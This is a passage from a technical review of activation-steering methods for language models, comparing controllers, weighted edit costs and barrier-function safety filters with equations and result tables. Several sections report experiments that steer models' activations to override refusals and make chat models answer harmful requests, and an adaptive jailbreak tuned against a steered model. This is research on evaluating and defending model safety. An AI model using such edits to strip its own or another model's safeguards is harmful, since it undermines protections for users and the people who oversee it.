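To see how much of the benefit comes from planning, they also built S-PID, a PID controller that pursues the same targets and measures the current activation, but doesn't model the layers ahead. They compared the two on highly toxic prompts. For Llama-3-8B, each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by the share of word pairs that were distinct, which falls when text becomes repetitive:

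| Strength λ | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.7 / 0.69 | 39.7 / 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 / 0.72 | 19.2 / 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 / 0.54 | 13.2 / 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 / 0.27 | 7.6 / 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 / 0.19 | 3.7 / 0.58 |
| 2.5 | – | 1.3 / 0.55 |

At the mildest setting, S-PID, the simpler controller, produced less toxic and more varied text. Planning helped only for strong reductions in toxicity, where S-PID's output collapsed into repetition. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that a mild target is easy to reach without damaging the text, leaving an optimal controller little to improve. If so, there is also reason to expect little from planning where LiSeCo's edits are already small.

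A-LQR also made answers to TruthfulQA more truthful. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 55.3% to 84.7%, but accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. The steering direction came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

An internal target can miss the intended behaviour, most clearly in a test where Skifstad and colleagues tried to override models' refusal of harmful requests. Unsteered, Gemma-2-9B refused every request. With A-LQR, it produced no recognisable refusals but gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time; otherwise it failed to address the request. Not refusing and complying were therefore different things inside the model. Editing every token position instead of only the last one raised the rate of harmful answers to 77%, so where an edit is made also affects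 how much it changes the text.

Neither Skifstad and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report a comparison with RE-Control or LiSeCo, although Skifstad and colleagues criticise both. A-LQR can be compared indirectly with LiSeCo because both were tested against Linear-AcT, with the same toxicity classifier and sampling settings. LiSeCo had no clear lead over Linear-AcT on toxicity, while A-LQR left 0.12% of Llama-3-8B's continuations toxic, against 1.04% for Linear-AcT. This suggests that A-LQR removes toxicity better than LiSeCo, but the prompts were different, and LiSeCo's text was closer to the unedited model's in perplexity.

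## What counts as a small change, and which states should be allowed

LiSeCo measures an edit by its Euclidean length and accepts every activation whose score lies on the right side of a flat boundary. RE-Control's stated penalty uses the same length. Euclidean length treats all directions alike, so a step that greatly changes the next-token probabilities counts the same as an equally long step that barely changes them. The flat boundary is also restrictive, because a single direction may not separate everything a user wants to keep from everything they want to exclude. Work from 2026 replaces the length measure, the flat boundary or both.

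### A cost that depends on direction

Let c be the change in w · h that the limit requires. LiSeCo finds the shortest edit with w · u = c. A weighted version instead solves

minimise ½uᵀGu subject to w · u = c

where G is a symmetric matrix that makes every edit cost something. If G is diagonal, each entry is the price of moving along one coordinate.

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Gu, must be a multiple of w. Otherwise some small movement would lower the cost without changing the score. So u is a multiple of G⁻¹w, and the condition w · u = c fixes which one:

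u = c G⁻¹w / (wᵀG⁻¹w)

With G = I, this is LiSeCo's edit. The choice of G affects only which edit counts as smallest. The weighted edit satisfies w · u = c for any G, so it still meets the probe's limit exactly, and the method can still leave the activation unchanged when its score is already within the limit.

In the running example, w = (3, 4), h = (0.4, 0.2), and a ceiling of 0.1 requires c = −4.197. Suppose moving along the first coordinate counts a hundred times as much as moving along the second, so G = diag(100, 1).

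| | Edit | Length | Cost ½uᵀGu | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (−0.504, −0.671) | 0.84 | 12.9 | 0.10 |
| Weighted | (−0.008, −1.043) | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The weighted edit is about a quarter longer, but its cost is less than a twentieth of the other's.

This can backfire if G measures how much the model's output changes. Suppose the probe's score depends on a coordinate that has no effect on the later layers. Movement along that coordinate counts as almost zero under G, so the weighted edit puts nearly all its movement there. The probe's score falls to 0.1, but the text stays as toxic as before. If the size of an edit is measured by its effect on the output, the score must also depend on the output.

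### Measuring the change in predictions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate G from the model itself. For a small edit, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after is approximately ½uᵀGu, with

G = JᵀHJ

J is the Jacobian of all the layers between the edited activation and the last-layer hidden state. H is the covariance of the rows of the output matrix M, weighted by the current next-token probabilities. H is large in directions that change the relative probabilities of likely tokens, and zero in directions that raise every token's score equally, because the softmax then gives the same probabilities.

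FishBack measures the concept at the last layer, along a direction β, to avoid edits that count as having no size but are useless. It replaces w with q = Jᵀβ, the gradient of this score with respect to the edited activation. To first order, an edit that doesn't change the last layer can't change the score.

In GPT-2 Small, G was far from a multiple of the identity. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the size G assigns to changes, had a median between 18 and 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where G had to be approximated, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096. In these models, a change of a given length therefore counts as small in most directions and very large in a few.

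The experiments changed verb forms. Given a passage of web text, each method raised the probability of inflected forms such as "runs" relative to "run", until the inflected forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pair's total. Wang and colleagues then measured how far the probabilities of all unrelated tokens had moved. One baseline used the same procedure with G = I, so the difference between the two shows what the weighting contributes:

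| Model | Median side effect, Euclidean ÷ FishBack | Cases in which FishBack had the smaller side effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, early and middle layers | 1.79 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, early and middle layers | 2.45 | 87% |

The advantage was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. G is more even there, so there is less to gain from the weighting.

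This is good evidence that Euclidean length is the wrong measure of a change if the aim is to leave other next-token probabilities alone. The evidence is weaker for finished text, because the tests measured one prediction at a time and covered only three kinds of verb ending, where the tokens that should change are easy to list. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because they prove that, within their approximation, a Euclidean edit can never produce a smaller divergence than theirs. But the proof can't show that a smaller divergence makes a long answer better.

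FishBack also takes far more compute than LiSeCo. On the larger models, it needs a few hundred partial forward passes for each next-token prediction.

### Protecting other features

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, which measures the size of an edit without running the later layers. If features are directions, an edit u changes the reading of feature f by f · u, and the squared change averaged over all features is uᵀE[ffᵀ]u. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST replaces E[ffᵀ] with Σ = E[hhᵀ], the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. The measure then gives more weight to changes in features that appear often or strongly in those activations.

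COAST also keeps the activation's length unchanged and sets its cosine similarity with a target direction to an exact value. These conditions confine the new activation to a sphere. In general, there is no simple formula for the point on the sphere that requires the smallest change, so COAST searches for it with gradient steps along the sphere. When Σ is the identity, the solution is to rotate the activation straight towards the target direction, a method known as Slerp.

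The experiments made four chat models comply with harmful requests and measured how much accuracy the models lost on six benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. COAST did much better than Activation Addition, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same success rate. However, the comparison that isolates the weighting is with Slerp. These are averages over steering strengths, in per cent:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, Slerp | COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | COAST |
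|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

The two methods are nearly tied, so most of the improvement over Activation Addition seems to come from controlling the activation's length and alignment, which Slerp also does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp did better to imperfect optimisation.

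They also report that their measure of damage predicts accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But each data point comes from a different steering strength. Stronger steering both increases the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the Euclidean length of the change might have correlated with accuracy about as well.

The weighting may even favour the wrong directions. In the earlier example of a probe that finds a value without being able to change it, the first coordinate is the value plus noise, the second is the noise alone, and later layers read their sum. If value and noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

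Σ = [2 1; 1 1]

Let the target direction be (1, 0), the change that occurs when the value itself rises by 1. Ignoring COAST's condition on length, the edit that minimizes uᵀΣu while making the required movement along (1, 0) is (1, −1). For this edit uᵀΣu is 1, compared with 2 for the natural change, but the edit doesn't change the sum that later layers use. A penalty based on Σ discourages movement in directions where activations usually vary, and later layers may be using those directions.

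*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a related cost to individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Each neuron gets a fixed multiplier that differs from 1 in proportion to g/F, where g measures how much scaling the neuron promotes the target behaviour and F measures how much it disturbs the model's output on general text. This is G⁻¹w with a diagonal G, and a budget sets the overall size of the changes. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 15.50% to 1.75%, while average capability fell by 1.11 points. An operator can build the multipliers into the weights, so they don't slow the model down, but they then apply to every input, including those that need no steering.

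### Several curved boundaries

A better measure of the size of a change doesn't help if the allowed region includes the wrong states. LiSeCo's language probe accepted Portuguese as Spanish because it divided all activations into two classes. Safety has a similar problem, since a response without violence may still reveal private information.

BarrierSteer, introduced by Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *Barrier Steering*, trains several small networks b₁, …, b_K (four in the main experiments) to score activations. The allowed region contains the activations to which no network gives a negative score. Because the networks are nonlinear, the region's boundary can curve.

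The training loss is

L = Σ_safe Σ_k [−b_k(h)]₊ + μ Σ_unsafe [min_k b_k(h) + ε]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, μ sets the weight of the second term, and ε is a safety margin. The first term penalises every network that rejects a safe activation. The second requires at least one network to reject each unsafe activation by the margin. The networks can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm without anyone labelling the kinds.

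The labels come from a classifier that judges the model's complete responses, and every token in a response gets the same label. Across nine types of attack, this produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. A network trained this way has to predict from an early token whether the response will turn out to be unsafe, which makes it more like RE-Control's value function than like LiSeCo's probes.

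BarrierSteer then merges the networks into one smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k exp(−κ b_k(h))

which never exceeds the lowest of the scores. If B is at least zero, every network therefore accepts the activation. The reverse doesn't hold. For scores of 0.5 and 0.2, B is 0.20 when κ = 100 but −0.35 when κ = 1, although both networks accept the activation.

### How BarrierSteer corrects an activation

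Let v be the movement of the activation since the previous token, h_i − h_{i−1}, at the one layer that BarrierSteer edits. When any network rejects h_i, the method looks for the movement closest to v that satisfies

∇B · (movement) + γB ≥ 0

where γ sets the strength (the paper writes α). This is the condition for a control barrier function, a tool that engineers use to keep robots out of forbidden areas. Outside the allowed region, B is negative, so the movement must make progress back, and faster the further outside the activation is.

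The edit that this adds to h_i is

u = [−γB(h_i) − ∇B · v]₊ ∇B / ‖∇B‖²

Like LiSeCo's, it is the shortest edit that meets a linear condition, but the condition concerns progress since the last token. A flat boundary makes the difference easy to see, because ∇B · v is then the change in B since the previous token. With γ = 0.1, three activations that all have B = −3 end up in different places:

| B at the previous token | B now | After BarrierSteer's step | After LiSeCo's rule with a limit of 0 |
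|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| −5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, the step cancels the fall and the activation ends inside the region. In the second, the activation ends outside it. In the third, BarrierSteer makes no edit because the activation has already moved far enough in the right direction, even though it is still unsafe by every measure.

### What a curved boundary does to the guarantee

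LiSeCo's guarantee depends on the pre-sigmoid score changing at a constant rate along the edit. With a curved boundary, the gradient at the starting point is only a local estimate, so the edit stops short of the boundary if B flattens out along the way.

Tran and colleagues prove that the violation, −B, shrinks by a factor of e^(−γ) per step, which is a 10% reduction when γ = 0.1 and 1% when γ = 0.01. The proof assumes that the activation moves smoothly from its current value, but the method makes a jump and measures it from the previous activation. In the third row of the table, the violation doesn't shrink at all, even with a flat boundary. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not reach the allowed region and that they have no worst-case guarantee for the text.

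A non-negative B still means that every network accepts the activation, and an operator can re-evaluate the networks after an edit to check whether it worked. Repeating the edit until every network accepts would restore a guarantee about the scores whenever this succeeds, but BarrierSteer makes at most one correction per token.

### What the safety tests found

The main tests used 80 harmful requests from HarmBench that were not in the training data. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that led to a harmful response. The adaptive attack, which was also absent from training, optimised its prompts against the steered model. All figures are percentages, without steering and then with BarrierSteer:

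| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of nine known attacks | 19.5 → 0.0 | 51.2 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 1.3 | 23.9 → 0.7 |
| Success of the adaptive attack | 70 → 53 | 74 → 20 | 72 → 2 | 62 → 25 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 28.0 → 32.0 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 27.6 → 29.4 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 → 73.7 | 64.2 → 62.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

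BarrierSteer defends well against known attacks, and three of the models keep nearly all their mathematical ability. Qwen2-1.5B loses about half, so the claim that BarrierSteer preserves usefulness doesn't hold for every model. The adaptive attack still succeeds about half the time on Gemma, though that result varied widely between runs.

Even with a boundary learned from data, the user still has to tune the steering strength, because the right value differs between models. Tran and colleagues state that these results use γ = 0.01, but for every model except Qwen the numbers match their results for γ = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack would have succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral, while at 0.1, Qwen would have refused 60% of harmless prompts.

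Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's trained networks just to decide when to apply a fixed steering vector to Gemma. The success rate of the known attacks fell only from 19.5% to 18.2%, or to 12.5% when they instead removed the activation's component along the vector. BarrierSteer reduced it to zero, so knowing when to steer was far from enough without its choice of edit. In tests by Ashrafi and colleagues, however, conditional steering with a fixed vector did about as well as value-guided steering.

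Another experiment tested whether the boundaries need to curve. It used Qwen2-1.5B and 14 networks, each trained on one category of harm from a dataset called WildGuardMix. Without steering, 22.8% of responses were harmful. The table shows the percentage that remained harmful when the boundaries were curved or flat, with two ways of enforcing them together:

| | Curved | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 conditions enforced separately | 1.82 | 8.87 |
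| Merged into B, with κ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.89 |

Curved boundaries worked better in both comparisons, although several flat ones already removed most of the harm. The upper row is the fairer comparison. With 14 networks and κ = 0.01, B is at least ln(14)/0.01, or 264, below the networks' average score. Unless that average is very large, B is negative even when every network classifies the activation as allowed, and any correction based on B will be very large. The published results for this experiment give only the rate of harmful responses, so we don't know how much such corrections might damage ordinary answers.

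BarrierSteer is fast despite its larger networks. A correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that uses a numerical search to enforce flat boundaries. Generating a set of responses took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### A floor on the value function

RE-Control and LiSeCo can meet in a single rule. RE-Control contributes its value function V, and LiSeCo contributes a limit, which here becomes a floor V_min on the predicted reward. The problem is to

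minimise ‖u‖² subject to V(h + u) ≥ V_min

Since V is nonlinear, replace V(h + u) with its local approximation V(h) + ∇V · u. The condition is then linear in u, so LiSeCo's argument applies with ∇V in place of w:

u = [V_min − V(h)]₊ ∇V / ‖∇V‖²

The edit points in the same direction as RE-Control's but is zero when the predicted reward is already high enough. If the edit's size is measured with a weight matrix G, the direction becomes G⁻¹∇V and the denominator becomes ∇VᵀG⁻¹∇V.

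With the curved value function from the earlier comparison, V(h) = ln(1 − σ(w · h)), a toxicity ceiling of 0.1 corresponds to V_min = ln 0.9. The rule makes no edit to (−1, 0), which already complies. For (0.4, 0.2), one application lowers the toxicity score from 0.88 to only 0.43, because V flattens out along the way. Further applications lower it to 0.21, 0.12 and then 0.10, and the total edit is then almost the same as LiSeCo's.

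Dividing by ‖∇V‖² can make the edit far too long where V is nearly flat. If V is the probability that the text is harmless, rather than the logarithm of that probability, the gradient of V at (1, 1) is tiny. The combined rule with a floor of 0.9 would then make an edit of length 198, over a hundred times as long as LiSeCo's 1.84. Any practical version would need to cap the edit's length.

A floor on reward is also harder to choose than a ceiling on toxicity. Each reward model has its own scale, and even within one model, the best possible answer to a difficult prompt may score lower than a mediocre answer to an easy one. A single floor could therefore be impossible to reach on the difficult prompt and too low to have any effect on the easy one.

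BarrierSteer tests a rule close to this one, but it uses learned safety scores instead of a predicted reward and a condition on progress instead of a fixed floor. BRT-Align also has a learned value function and a threshold, but it finds its edits by search instead of using this formula.

BRACS, a method for models that describe images, uses this formula but replaces V with the current token's average attention score for the image, taken before the softmax (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*). In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words with the least attention to the image named something that wasn't in the image, compared with 9–12% of those with more attention. Because the score is linear in the activation, one step reaches the floor exactly, as in LiSeCo, which Jana and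 colleagues credit for the structure of their update.

When LLaVA generated captions by random sampling, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 56.6% to 47.2%, and the captions mentioned as many of the objects that were present as before. On yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 83.6 to 86.4.

Jana and colleagues also multiplied the edit by different constants, which tests whether the smallest sufficient edit is the right one. On the hardest questions, LLaVA's F1 score was 82.1 without steering, 82.3 with half the edit, 83.0 with the exact edit and 81.7 with one and a half times the edit. This fits the argument for stopping at the floor, but the gain is small and depends on where the floor is. The score fell to 81.6 when the floor was one unit lower and to 82.3 when it was one unit higher. Jana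 and colleagues chose the floor on these same questions, so the exact edit's advantage could be smaller on new ones.
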